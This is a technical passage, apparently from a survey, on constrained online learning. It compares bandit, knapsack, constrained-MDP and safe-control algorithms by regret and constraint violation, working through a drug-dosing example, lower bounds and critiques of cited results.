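The difference from hard enforcement is largest when A and B are the only doses and each dose must respect the limit. As shown earlier, a doctor who must be safe can then almost never try B, and loses about 6,900 over 10,000 patients if B's cost is 0.3. An optimistic doctor prescribes B from the first day and loses nothing in that case. If B's cost is 0.7, the optimistic doctor keeps prescribing B until the lower end of the confidence interval for its cost rises above 0.4. With the confidence radius √(2 log T/n), this takes about 205 patients, for a total violation of about 61. Chen (2024), in *Constrained learning in the bandit setting*,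 proves that this approach can keep both regret and violation to order log T for a finite list of actions.

### Why regret or violation must reach √T

With a continuous range of doses, the learner needs much more data because it has to find the exact dose at which the cost reaches the limit. Gangrade and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional problem. An action is a number x between 0 and 1, its reward is x, its cost is ax, and the limit is ¼. The hidden number a is either (1 + κ)/2 or (1 − κ)/2, for some small κ. The best action is 1/(4a), which is slightly below ½ in the first case and slightly above it in the second.

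Of the other two corners, action 0 earns at least 0.4 less than the oracle, and action 1 exceeds the limit by at least ⅛. If the learner knew the limits, gaps this large would allow regret of order log²T, because an optimistic learner would play only corners of the feasible region and would soon rule out the bad ones.

When a is hidden, the learner needs about 1/κ² noisy observations to tell its two possible values apart. Gangrade and colleagues set κ = 1/√T, so that T rounds are barely enough. Every action above the midpoint between the two best actions breaks the limit by at least κ/4 if a is the larger value, and every action below it loses at least κ/2 if a is the smaller value. Over T rounds, these violations or losses add up to order κT = √T. For T ≥ 16, they prove that the expected regret or the expected violation is at least √T/64 in one of the two problems, which is about 16 for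 a million rounds.

By the theorem, for every algorithm there is a problem, with other corners at least ⅛ worse than the best one, in which the larger of expected regret and expected violation is at least of order √T. The problem depends on the horizon, because κ does. An algorithm can still do better on a particular problem. For example, a learner that always plays 0.4 has no regret and no violation when a = 0.625, because 0.4 is the best action there. So Gangrade and Saligrama's summary that the bound holds "no matter the instance" is too strong if taken literally. The abstract of the 2022 version is also too strong, because it refers to √T regret "and" violations, while the theorem supports only "or". LC-LUCB, for instance, has √T regret with no violations.

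Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints*, prove a more local result for settings such as a platform that recommends films and must guarantee each provider a minimum average revenue. They fix one problem and consider others close to it. For every horizon of at least 16 rounds, every policy has regret plus violation of order √T in at least one of these problems. The preprint, *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (2025), attributes this to the learner's mistaken beliefs, since too much pessimism reduces reward and too much optimism breaks a guarantee.

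*Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* shows how quickly regret rises as the permitted violation falls. It uses versions of the two worlds described earlier, one of which allows every action between 0 and 1 and the other only 0. If a learner keeps its violation to at most V in both, its worst-case regret is at least

$$\frac{T}{4}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{4V^2}{\sigma^2T}\Big),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For T = 10,000 and σ = 1, this is about 46 if V is 100 and about 920 if V is 50. A learner that caps its violation at a fixed multiple of √T therefore has regret proportional to T. This doesn't contradict the guarantee for DOSS, whose violation bound contains an extra logarithmic factor.

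As V approaches zero, the bound approaches T/4, so hard enforcement fails completely in this problem. It fails because the only safe action in the second world, 0, has a safety gap of zero. In the problem of Gangrade and colleagues, the same action has a gap of ¼, which leaves a cautious learner enough room to explore.

### Counting the active limits

The lower bound does not rule out one of the two totals being much smaller than √T. Gangrade and colleagues prove that DOSS has regret of at most order log²T, while its violation remains of order √T.

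The proof covers regions with flat sides, formed by known and hidden limits together. In d dimensions, a corner of such a region is a point where d limits are active (hold with equality). The learner doesn't know exactly where the hidden limits lie, so it can't locate the corners exactly. But there are only finitely many ways to choose which d limits are active. An optimistic learner always chooses a corner of some region consistent with the data, so each action corresponds to at least one such choice.

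One of the paper's examples can be read as a choice of doses $x_1$ and $x_2$ for two drugs. The reward is $x_1+2x_2$. The doctor knows that the first dose can be at most 1 and that the second cannot be negative or exceed the first. The hidden cost is $x_2$, with a limit of ½. There are six pairs of limits, and for each wrong pair one can work out how large $u_t$ must be before DOSS could choose it:

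| Active limits | Corner | True outcome | Smallest $u_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2=½$, $x_1=1$ | (1, ½) | best, earns 2 | – |
| $x_2=½$, $x_1=x_2$ | (½, ½) | earns 1.5 | ⅛ |
| $x_1=x_2$, $x_1=1$ | (1, 1) | exceeds the limit by ½ | ½ |
| $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$ | (1, 0) | earns 1 | 1 |
| $x_2=½$, $x_2=0$ | none | the two lines are parallel | 1 |
| $x_1=x_2$, $x_2=0$ | (0, 0) | earns 0 | 2 |

In the second row, an error of u can move the corner to (½ + u, ½ + u), which earns 1.5 + 3u. By the first inequality above, DOSS never plays an action that earns less than 2 − u, so it can choose this corner only if 1.5 + 3u ≥ 2 − u, which means u ≥ ⅛.

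The smallest number in the last column is the gap Γ of the problem, here ⅛. The squares $u_t^2$ add up to about d² log²T, so $u_t$ can reach Γ in at most about d² log²T/Γ² rounds. In all other rounds, the learner has the right limits active. Under a mild condition on the limits, its action then yields at least as much reward as the oracle's, except perhaps in the first d rounds. In the example, the learner prescribes the full dose of the first drug and slightly too much of the second.

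Regret therefore comes almost entirely from rounds with $u_t\ge\Gamma$. In these rounds $u_t\le u_t^2/\Gamma$, so total regret is at most of order d² log²T/Γ. Violations continue in the other rounds and can add up to √T.

The same step limits large violations. A learner can exceed the limit by more than a tolerance ε only when $u_t>\varepsilon$, so the excess in all such rounds adds up to at most order d² log²T/ε. DOSS doesn't need to know ε, so this bound holds for every ε at once. If the learner knows that the hidden cost parameters come from a finite list, a modified version of DOSS has regret and violation of order log²T even without a tolerance.

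The √T bound can still be the better guarantee for many rounds. With two dimensions, one hidden limit, Γ = ⅛ and δ = 0.05, the paper's √T formula bounds regret after 10,000 rounds by about 3,800, and its log²T formula by about 11,600. The log²T bound becomes lower only after about 145,000 rounds.

DOSS did much better than either bound in 30 simulated runs of the two-drug example, each with 10,000 rounds. Its average regret was practically zero, although a few runs reached about 100. In most runs it chose a wrong pair of limits in fewer than 100 rounds. The total violation was about 800, or 0.08 per round against a limit of 0.5. Violation beyond a tolerance of 0.05 had almost stopped growing by round 5,000.

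Safe-LTS, which enforces the limit strictly, had a regret of about 3,000 on the same problem. Gangrade and colleagues conclude that DOSS approaches the limit from outside much faster than Safe-LTS does from inside. Comparing DOSS's violation of 800 with Safe-LTS's regret of 3,000 exaggerates the difference, because the two figures are in different units. In the example, a second dose that is 0.1 too high adds 0.1 to the violation, while one that is 0.1 too low adds 0.2 to the regret, so DOSS's violation is equivalent to a regret of 1,600.

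A learner can also keep violation low and accept more regret. Ben Yahmed and colleagues compare two algorithms for the film platform. OLP is optimistic about both the revenue it maximises and the revenue guarantees, and has regret of order log²T and violation of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. OPLP is pessimistic about the guarantees, and the two rates are reversed. Neither algorithm starts with a policy known to be safe. When OPLP can't find a policy that meets the guarantees under pessimistic estimates, it temporarily uses the optimistic rule. It therefore needs the guarantees to leave some slack, and its violation bound grows as the slack shrinks. If the guarantees don't affect the best policy, OLP keeps both regret and violation to order log²T.

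### Random draws instead of a search

DOSS is NP-hard to compute in general. A relaxed version solves $(2d)^{m+1}$ convex problems in each round, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $m$ is the number of hidden limits. That is 64 problems for four dimensions and one limit, but about 3.6 trillion for nine dimensions and nine limits.

E-COLTS and R-COLTS, which Gangrade and Saligrama proposed in 2025, replace this search with random draws. Like S-COLTS, they use a single random vector to draw both the reward and cost parameters. They then play the best action for these parameters without first moving it towards a known safe one.

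Without a known safe action, the drawn limits may rule out every action. E-COLTS handles this by forcing exploration of a fixed set of widely spaced actions until the estimates are accurate enough, which takes a number of rounds that grows roughly as √T. This works if some action has a positive safety gap, even if the learner doesn't know which. R-COLTS instead makes several draws in each round, solves the problem for each, and keeps the draw whose best action has the highest predicted reward. It requires only that some action satisfies the true limits. With the setting used in its proof and an error parameter of 0.05, it makes 87 draws in round 10,000.

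| Algorithm | Must exist | Regret | Violation | Problems per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOSS | a feasible action | d√T | d√T | NP-hard in general |
| E-COLTS | an action with a positive safety gap | h · d^(3/2)√T, plus a term in 1/gap⁴ | d^(3/2)√T | at most one |
| R-COLTS | a feasible action | d^(3/2)√T | d^(3/2)√T | order log t |

The rates omit logarithmic factors. In the row for E-COLTS, h is again 1 plus the ratio of the oracle's advantage over an action to that action's safety gap, but the bound uses the action that makes the total smallest. The extra term can be large. For a gap of 0.05, 1/gap⁴ is 160,000.

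Gangrade and Saligrama tested the method on a problem with nine dimensions and nine hidden limits, in 100 runs of 50,000 rounds. With one draw per round and no forced exploration, the median regret was about 600. The violation was roughly 3,300, or 0.066 per round. Every limit was 0.27, so the largest excess in a round averaged about a quarter of the limit. One extra draw per round reduced regret considerably and increased violation slightly, as expected of a more optimistic learner. S-COLTS, which started from a known safe action, broke no limits in 100 runs on the same problem.

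The experiment doesn't test two of the theoretical questions. The random vectors had a length of 0.5, while the proofs require about 5.2, so the guarantees don't cover these runs. The zero action was also safe under every possible draw, so the learner's problem always had a solution.

### Learners that repeat their decisions

Two hospitals that run the same learning algorithm on similar patients can end up with different treatment policies because the data are noisy. Bollini, Genalti and colleagues (2026), in *Replicable Constrained Bandits*, design algorithms that avoid this. An algorithm is replicable if two runs on the same problem, with fresh data but the same internal random numbers, play the same sequence of policies with probability at least 1 − ρ.

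The algorithm for soft limits, DEBORA-S, uses doubly optimistic play but computes a new policy only when the number of times it has played some action has doubled. It also rounds each estimated mean to the middle of a cell in a randomly shifted grid, so small differences between two data sets usually disappear. Regret and violation are both of order √T.

Bollini and colleagues' conclusion that replicability barely worsens the bounds is true only of how the bounds grow with T. Their bounds contain the factor $mK^2\sqrt{KT}/\rho$, apart from logarithms and a small correction to ρ. For ten actions, one limit and ρ = 0.1, this factor is a thousand times the usual √(KT).

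If DEBORA-S chooses an unsafe policy, it keeps that policy until the next update, and the intervals between updates get longer as the trial goes on. Another algorithm, DEBORA-H, avoids violations with high probability by mixing each policy with one known to be safe. Like other methods for hard enforcement, it has a regret bound inversely proportional to the safety gap.

### The dispute over soft limits

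Chen and colleagues defend small violations on practical grounds. Engineers usually build in wide safety factors, so a load slightly above the nominal limit rarely breaks anything. A limit on expected cost also already allows some harm. In the running example, even the oracle makes 40% of patients ill, and a doctor who prescribes the dose p = 0.6 makes 46% ill.

A safe starting action can also be hard to find, and even giving no treatment may not qualify. Gangrade and colleagues point to treatments in which each dose of one drug requires a proportional dose of another to control its side effects. If the limit applies to the balance between the two, giving neither drug leaves a safety gap of zero, and hard enforcement can't start from there. They also object that papers on hard enforcement don't account for the search for a safe action. *Feasible Action Search for Bandit Linear Programs via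 Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) studies this search separately. Its learner tests actions until it finds one with nearly the largest possible safety gap or detects that no action satisfies the limits. Since the learner doesn't know the limits at the start, some of these tests may themselves be unsafe.

The strength of the case for soft limits depends on how harm grows with the excess cost. After t rounds, the excess of a doubly optimistic learner is typically about 1/√t. If the harm in a round is proportional to the excess raised to a power h, total harm is then of the following order, apart from logarithmic factors in the first two rows:

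| Harm in a round | Total harm |
|---|---|
| Square root of the excess (h = ½) | T^(3/4) |
| Proportional to the excess (h = 1) | √T |
| Square of the excess (h = 2) | log²T |

Gangrade and colleagues prove that these rates are upper bounds for DOSS. For h below 2, they also show that no algorithm can improve on them in the worst case without regret of order √T. As h approaches zero, a tiny breach becomes almost as harmful as a large one, and total harm grows almost in proportion to T. The defence is therefore strong for a drug that slightly lowers a liver score, but weak for an aircraft that crashes whenever its controller setting is unsafe.

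For some harms, even a single violation is unacceptable. Bollini and colleagues note that an optimistic learner's first policy can be unsafe because the learner has not yet ruled anything out. Later policies can be unsafe too, since the learner tends to play at the edge of the region it considers possible. A guarantee that violations grow slowly does not protect the first patient, who in the running example has a 0.7 chance of nausea when the limit is 0.4.

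Regret favours the optimistic learner, because regret does not include the cost of violations. The problem with two doses and a limit on each dose shows this clearly. The table compares a doctor who always prescribes A with the optimistic doctor described above, over 10,000 patients:

| | Signed regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| B's cost is 0.3, always A | 7,000 | 0 |
| B's cost is 0.3, optimistic | 0 | 0 |
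| B's cost is 0.7, always A | 0 | 0 |
| B's cost is 0.7, optimistic | −144 | 61 |

The optimistic doctor has lower regret in both cases. In the second case, the advantage comes entirely from the 205 patients who received an unsafe dose. About 144 more of them recover than would have on A, and about 123 more feel sick. Many hospitals would accept the extra sickness if the alternative was to risk losing 7,000 recoveries. If the side effect were permanent organ damage instead of nausea, a hospital might forbid even the first prescription of B. The cautious doctor's regret of 7,000 would then result from that decision and would not be evidence that the doctor had learned badly.

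## Budgets, states and changing conditions

So far, the limit has applied to each round separately, so the oracle could choose its policy for each round independently. This no longer works if rounds share a budget, rewards and costs change over time, or an action affects later situations. The oracle may then have to plan ahead, and some comparators are given information about the future.

### An oracle with a budget

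*Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) studies problems in which every action yields a reward and uses up resources. Each resource i has a known budget $b_i$ for the whole horizon, and the process ends when a budget runs out. Time is also a resource, with a budget of T rounds. For example, a shop might have 100 items to sell to 10,000 customers and have to find out which prices they will accept.

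The comparator is given the distribution of each action's reward and consumption, but does not see the individual draws in advance. Unlike the earlier oracles, it needs past observations, because the best action depends on how much of each budget is left.

Suppose a doctor has five patients and must stop treating once two of them have had nausea, which is the same average limit of 0.4. A doctor who knows the probabilities for A and B can find the best policy by working backwards from the last patient. The first patient receives B. The second also receives B if the first has no nausea, and A otherwise. This policy relieves the symptoms of 2.57 patients on average, compared with 2.18 for a doctor who tosses a coin for each patient.

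With many rounds and resources, this calculation becomes too large, and Badanidiyuru and colleagues doubt that an efficient algorithm exists. They therefore bound the oracle's reward with a linear program that replaces random outcomes with their averages:

$$\max_{\xi}\ \sum_x \xi_x\,r(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_x \xi_x\,c_i(x)\le b_i\ \text{ for each resource } i,\qquad \xi_x\ge 0 .$$

Here $\xi_x$ is the number of times the policy plays action x, which may be a fraction, and $c_i(x)$ is the action's expected use of resource i. The program gives an upper bound on the best policy's expected reward. The best policy never exceeds a budget, so the expected number of times it plays each action satisfies every constraint, and the program's maximum is at least the policy's expected reward. This argument requires the process to stop before an action could exceed a budget. Badanidiyuru and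 colleagues stop it just after a budget is exceeded, which can let the best policy earn slightly more than the bound.

For the five patients, the program's solution uses each dose 2.5 times and has a value of 2.75. For 10,000 patients and 4,000 permitted cases of nausea, it uses each dose 5,000 times and has a value of 5,500 recoveries. Both values equal T times 0.55, the oracle's value per patient when the limit applies to each round's policy.

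In ordinary bandits, the oracle plays a single action, but under a budget any single action can earn far less than a mixture. Suppose a doctor has three drugs that always work and 100 doses of each. Using only one drug cures 100 patients, while rotating among all three cures 300. With n such drugs, rotating cures n times as many patients as using one. A learner therefore has to search over mixtures of actions, as it does when a limit applies to the policy as a whole.

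One of the paper's algorithms does this with prices. The linear program implies a price for each resource, which is the reward that one more unit would bring. In the example with 10,000 patients, one more permitted case of nausea is worth 1.17 recoveries. The algorithm estimates such prices, raises them for resources it is using up quickly, and plays the action with the highest ratio of optimistic reward to optimistic resource cost. Let V be the oracle's total reward, K the number of actions and b the smallest budget, after scaling so that no action uses more than one unit of a resource per round. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

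$$\sqrt{KV}+V\sqrt{K/b},$$

and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The bound uses V instead of T because a budget can keep rewards far below T. The shop with 100 items, each priced at 1 or less, cannot lose more than 100, so a regret bound of √T = 100 would be useless.

The learner does not need a safe action, because it can test anything while the budget lasts. The doctor with a budget of 4,000 cases may give B to all of the first 5,000 patients. A budget makes learning much easier than a limit in every round does, but it protects individual patients much less.

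### Knowing the averages or knowing the draws

Comparators with a budget can differ in what they know about chance events. *Online Allocation and Pricing* (Vera, Banerjee and Gurvich, 2019) discusses a shop that already knows the distribution of what customers will pay. One common comparator, the "prophet", also knows what each customer will pay. Suppose half of the customers would pay 1 and half would pay 0.5, and the shop has plenty of stock. Whether the shop charges 0.5 or 1, it earns 0.5 per customer on average, while the prophet charges each customer the most they will pay and earns 0.75. The shop earns 0.25 less per customer than the prophet however many customers arrive, even though it has nothing left to learn about demand.

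Another common comparator, like the linear program above, replaces all random quantities with their averages. Vera and colleagues note that in pricing problems, regret against this comparator can still be of order √T for every policy. The same kind of gap appears in the five-patient example, where the program's value is 2.75 but the best policy that knows the probabilities earns only 2.57. Regret against the program's value therefore includes a loss that better knowledge of the distributions could not remove. Vera and colleagues instead give the comparator only part of the information about the future, and obtain pricing policies whose regret stays bounded as T grows.

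### A limit on the long-run average

A weaker requirement is that the average cost stays within the limit in the long run. *Adaptive Policies for Sequential Sampling under Incomplete Information and a Cost* (Burnetas and Kanavetas, 2018) analyses this case for a learner that knows the cost of each action but not its reward. The comparator, the "complete information" policy, again solves the linear program for mixtures, but it no longer has to randomise because only the long-run proportions matter. The doctor who alternates between A and B therefore does as well here as the one who tosses a coin.

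Burnetas and Kanavetas's learner solves the linear program with its current estimates of the rewards, but it also plays each action from time to time, less and less often, regardless of the estimates. For example, a doctor could give B to patients 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Among the first 10,000 patients, 100 prescriptions are forced, or 1%, and the share keeps falling. The forced trials never stop, so the estimates converge to the true rewards, but the trials become too rare to affect the average reward or cost.

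The learner's average reward converges to the comparator's with probability 1. This result gives no rate of convergence, and the paper compares rates only in simulations. The safety requirement also places no limit on any finite trial. Giving B to the first million patients wouldn't violate it, provided the average eventually came down.

### When the best policy in hindsight is out of reach

All these comparators rely on fixed distributions. When an adversary instead chooses the conditions in each round, the usual comparator is the best fixed policy in hindsight, the one that would have earned the most under the conditions that occurred while keeping the average cost within the limit. Without a cost limit, a learner can match this comparator's average reward in the long run. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) prove in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* that this is impossible in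 general when average cost is limited.

In their example, the learner chooses between two actions, here called risky and cautious, and the adversary chooses between mild and harsh conditions. Costs are measured relative to the limit, so the average cost must be at most zero:

| | Mild conditions | Harsh conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action | reward 1, cost −1 | reward 1, cost 1 |
| Cautious action | reward 0, cost −1 | reward −1, cost −1 |

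Suppose conditions are harsh at first. Because they might stay harsh forever, the learner must at some point bring its average cost down to about zero. If it has done so after n rounds, it has played the risky action in at most half of them, for an average reward of at most 0. If the next n rounds are mild, it can earn at most 1 in each, so its average reward over all 2n rounds is at most ½. In hindsight, always playing the risky action would have earned 1 per round at an average cost of exactly zero. The adversary can repeat this pattern with much longer blocks each time, so that earlier rounds barely affect the average and the shortfall of about ½ recurs.

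To match the comparator, the learner would have had to play the risky action throughout the harsh rounds without knowing that mild rounds would follow. Even a learner that knows the whole table can fall short in this way, so the shortfall comes from not knowing future conditions, not from hidden parameters.

Mannor and colleagues also determine how much reward a learner can guarantee. If q is the share of harsh rounds, the best policy in hindsight earns 1 per round when q is at most ½, and ½ + 1/(2q) − q when q is larger. With a single limit, the most a learner can guarantee is the largest convex function of q that never exceeds this hindsight reward. In the example, that function is the straight line 1 − q, which gives ½ at q = ½. The learner can reach it by forecasting the next round's conditions and playing the best feasible policy for the forecast. The forecasts must be calibrated, which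 means, for instance, that when they give harsh conditions a 30% chance, about 30% of those rounds turn out harsh.

The problem disappears if the costs depend only on the learner's actions. The adversary can still change the rewards, but it cannot change how much risk the learner can take.

### Weaker comparators and guaranteed fractions

One response to the impossibility result is to restrict the comparator. Sridharan and Yoo use the best fixed action that is safe in every round. In the example, if mixtures are allowed, a fixed policy that must respect the limit in harsh rounds can play the risky action with probability at most ½. It earns ½ in mild rounds and 0 in harsh ones, or ¼ on average if each occurs half the time. The learner that earned ½ now beats the comparator, although its behaviour has not changed.

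*Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) proposes a comparator between these two extremes, which must meet the budget over every window of K rounds. With K = 1 it must stay within the limit in every round, and with K = T it is the comparator that Mannor and colleagues showed a learner cannot match. If K grows more slowly than T, a learner can meet the long-term budget with regret that also grows more slowly than T.

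Another response is to restrict the adversary. In *Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints* (2017), the adversary chooses the losses, but the constraints are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The comparator knows all the losses and this distribution and must satisfy the constraints only on average.

A similar problem arises with budgets. Suppose a learner can act in at most 100 of 200 rounds. Each action earns 0.5 in the first 100 rounds, while in the last 100 either every action earns 1 or every action earns nothing. The best plan in hindsight earns 100 if late actions earn 1, and 50 if they earn nothing. A learner that uses two-thirds of its budget early earns about 67 or 33, which is two-thirds of the best plan's reward in either case. No learner can guarantee a larger fraction, because using more of the budget early lowers its reward in the first case and using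 less lowers it in the second. If the budget and the number of rounds T are scaled up together, the learner's regret grows in proportion to T, but the fraction stays the same.

*Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses the competitive ratio, which is the comparator's reward divided by the learner's. The possible futures are usually more varied than in this example, and the guarantee is weaker. The paper's algorithm has a ratio of order log T against the best fixed distribution over actions, where T is the horizon, and the paper proves that no algorithm can improve on this order. The guarantee holds under any conditions, but it allows the learner to earn a shrinking fraction of the comparator's reward as T grows.

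### When actions change later situations

A constrained Markov decision process adds states to the problem. The learner sees the current state s and chooses an action a. The state and action determine the reward r(s, a), the cost c(s, a), and the probability p(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. The hidden parameters are usually the transition probabilities p.

If the limit applies to the long-run average cost, the oracle can again solve a linear program. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, write it in terms of q(s, a), the share of time in which the process is in state s and the policy plays a:

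$$\max_q\ \sum_{s,a}q(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}q(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le\tau,\qquad \sum_a q(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}q(s,a)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\ \text{ for each } s' .$$

The last condition requires the process to enter each state as often as it leaves it. The shares must also be nonnegative and sum to one. To turn the solution into a policy, the oracle plays action a in state s with probability q(s, a) divided by the total share of s.

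One of the paper's examples can be read as a machine that is either idle or running. While running, it earns 1 and uses one unit of power per step, and it stops with probability 0.5. When it is idle, a gentle start succeeds with probability 0.5 and a forceful one with probability θ, which the learner doesn't know. Suppose θ is 0.8 and average power use must be at most 0.55. Always using the forceful start keeps the machine running 62% of the time, which exceeds the power limit. The oracle uses it with probability 0.37, which lowers the running time to 55%. If θ were 0.9, that probability would be 0.28, so even which policies are feasible depends on how the system moves between states.

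An ordinary optimistic learner would always use the forceful start and break the limit. Singh and colleagues' algorithm instead looks for the most favourable transition probabilities and a policy that meets the limit under them. If every stationary policy eventually settles into a single group of states, the algorithm's reward regret and total excess cost are at most of order T^(2/3). They also show that a learner can make its reward regret arbitrarily small by allowing more excess cost.

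Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy (2024), in *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, reach √T for both scores, averaged over a prior. Their learner draws transition probabilities from its posterior and solves the linear program for them. If the program has no solution, the learner explores the states it has visited least. Their formula for violation takes the positive part of the excess in every step. Taken literally, this formula would make even the oracle's violation grow in proportion to T in the machine example, because each step in which the machine runs exceeds the average limit by 0.45. The √T rate can therefore hold only if steps below the limit may offset steps above it.

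### Safe posterior sampling

Many papers divide time into episodes that all start from the same state. Each episode then counts as a round, and T is the number of episodes. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2023) compares its learner with the best policy that knows the true transition probabilities and whose expected cost per episode is at most τ. The learner knows the rewards and costs, has a prior over the transition probabilities, and draws one possible set of them before each episode.

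The learner doesn't need a safe policy to start with. It only needs to know a cost level $c_0$ below τ that some policy can achieve in every world the prior allows. It aims for a limit slightly below τ, with a margin that shrinks like 1/√t, and raises its price on cost when the policy it has chosen is too costly for the drawn transitions. For episodes of H steps with n states and K actions, Bayesian regret is at most of order

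$$\frac{H^{2.5}}{\tau-c_0}\,n\sqrt{KT},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The expected total excess cost stays below a constant, however many episodes there are.

This safety guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it averages over the prior and lets low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones. The constant can also be very large. With ten steps, five states, three actions and τ − $c_0$ = 1, the paper's formula gives a margin larger than 1 for about the first two million episodes. There may be no policy that meets the tightened limit during this period. The learner may still behave cautiously, since its penalty on cost keeps rising, but the theorem guarantees little until the margin shrinks.

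### Changing rewards with a strict limit

*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, October 2026) lets an adversary change the losses in every episode, while the costs come from a fixed, unknown distribution. Its comparator is the best fixed policy in hindsight among those whose true expected cost is within the limit. The impossibility result does not apply because the adversary cannot change the expected costs.

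The learner must know a policy that respects every limit with a margin of at least d. Some other policy may have a larger margin, and ρ is the largest that any policy achieves. With high probability, the algorithm breaks no limit in any episode, and its regret is at most of order

$$\frac{\sqrt T}{\rho}+\frac{1}{d\rho},$$

apart from logarithms and factors for the size of the problem. It first looks for a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2, mixing each candidate with the known policy so that the mixture is certainly safe. It then uses the new policy as its safe starting point.

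This search helps most when the known policy is close to the limit. The established drug discussed earlier had a margin of 0.02, while low dose A has a margin of 0.3. For 10,000 patients, ignoring constants, a bound of order √T/d would be about 5,000 with the established drug's margin, while the new bound is about 333 + 167 = 500.

Zuo and Stradi prove that no safe algorithm can improve on either term in the worst case. For the first term, they use an action whose cost is either exactly at the limit or about 1/√T above it. T episodes are barely enough to tell the two cases apart, so a safe learner has to keep giving a probability of about 1/(ρ√T) to safer but worse actions. Over T episodes, this adds about √T/ρ to the regret. The argument doesn't seem to need changing rewards. If it doesn't, it also bears on the question that Pacchiano and colleagues left open for ordinary safe bandits. It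 suggests that a safety gap does multiply the √T term, although the relevant gap is the largest available one, not that of the known safe action.

The second term arises because the learner starts with a small margin. Suppose the costs of two promising actions are swapped between two possible worlds. A policy that is safe in both worlds can choose these actions with a total probability of only about d/ρ, and each trial provides information of order ρ². The learner therefore gains about dρ of information per episode and needs about 1/(dρ) episodes to find out which world it is in.

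### Controlling a physical system

In control problems, the state is often a list of continuous quantities, such as positions and speeds. Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear*, a paper from April 2026, study the linear quadratic regulator, in which

$$x_{t+1}=A_*x_t+B_*u_t+w_t .$$

Here $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the control input and $w_t$ Gaussian noise. The learner doesn't know the matrices $A_*$ and $B_*$. Its objective is to minimise a quadratic cost while keeping certain linear combinations of state and input below a bound at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. The comparator knows both matrices and uses the best stable linear controller $u_t=Kx_t$, with K fixed, that satisfies the same constraints.

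Suppose a room's deviation from its target temperature follows $x_{t+1}=0.9x_t+u_t+w_t$, where $w_t$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1. With no limit on the heating input $u_t$, the controller that minimises the mean squared deviation sets $u_t=-0.9x_t$. Only the noise remains, so the mean squared deviation is 1. If the input must stay below 1 with probability 95%, its standard deviation can be at most 1/1.645 ≈ 0.61. The comparator then sets $u_t\approx-0.57x_t$ and has a mean squared deviation of about 1.12. A learner that doesn't know the coefficients of $x_t$ and $u_t$ has to estimate them while respecting the same limit.

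Hutchinson and colleagues' algorithm computes an optimistic target for the variances and covariances of state and input. It then moves this target towards the one that doing nothing would produce, until it can certify that the constraints hold, much as S-COLTS does with actions. It also changes its policy slowly. The state still depends on earlier inputs, so a sudden change could break a constraint even if both the old and new policies are safe in the long run.

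For long enough horizons, regret is of order √T with high probability, up to logarithmic factors, and the constraints hold at every step. Earlier work on multidimensional systems achieved only T^(2/3) regret, but under stricter constraints that had to hold for every possible disturbance in a bounded set. The new guarantee assumes that doing nothing keeps the system stable and satisfies the constraints with a margin, or that the learner knows a linear controller that does. It also requires noise in every direction and a known bound on the size of the matrices.

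A constraint with δ = 0.05 allows a breach in 5% of steps, or about 500 in 10,000. The comparator is also limited, because it is only the best linear controller. A nonlinear controller that knows the matrices might do better under the same constraints, for example by reacting proportionally to small deviations and capping the input for large ones. Regret against the linear comparator would not include the difference between the two.
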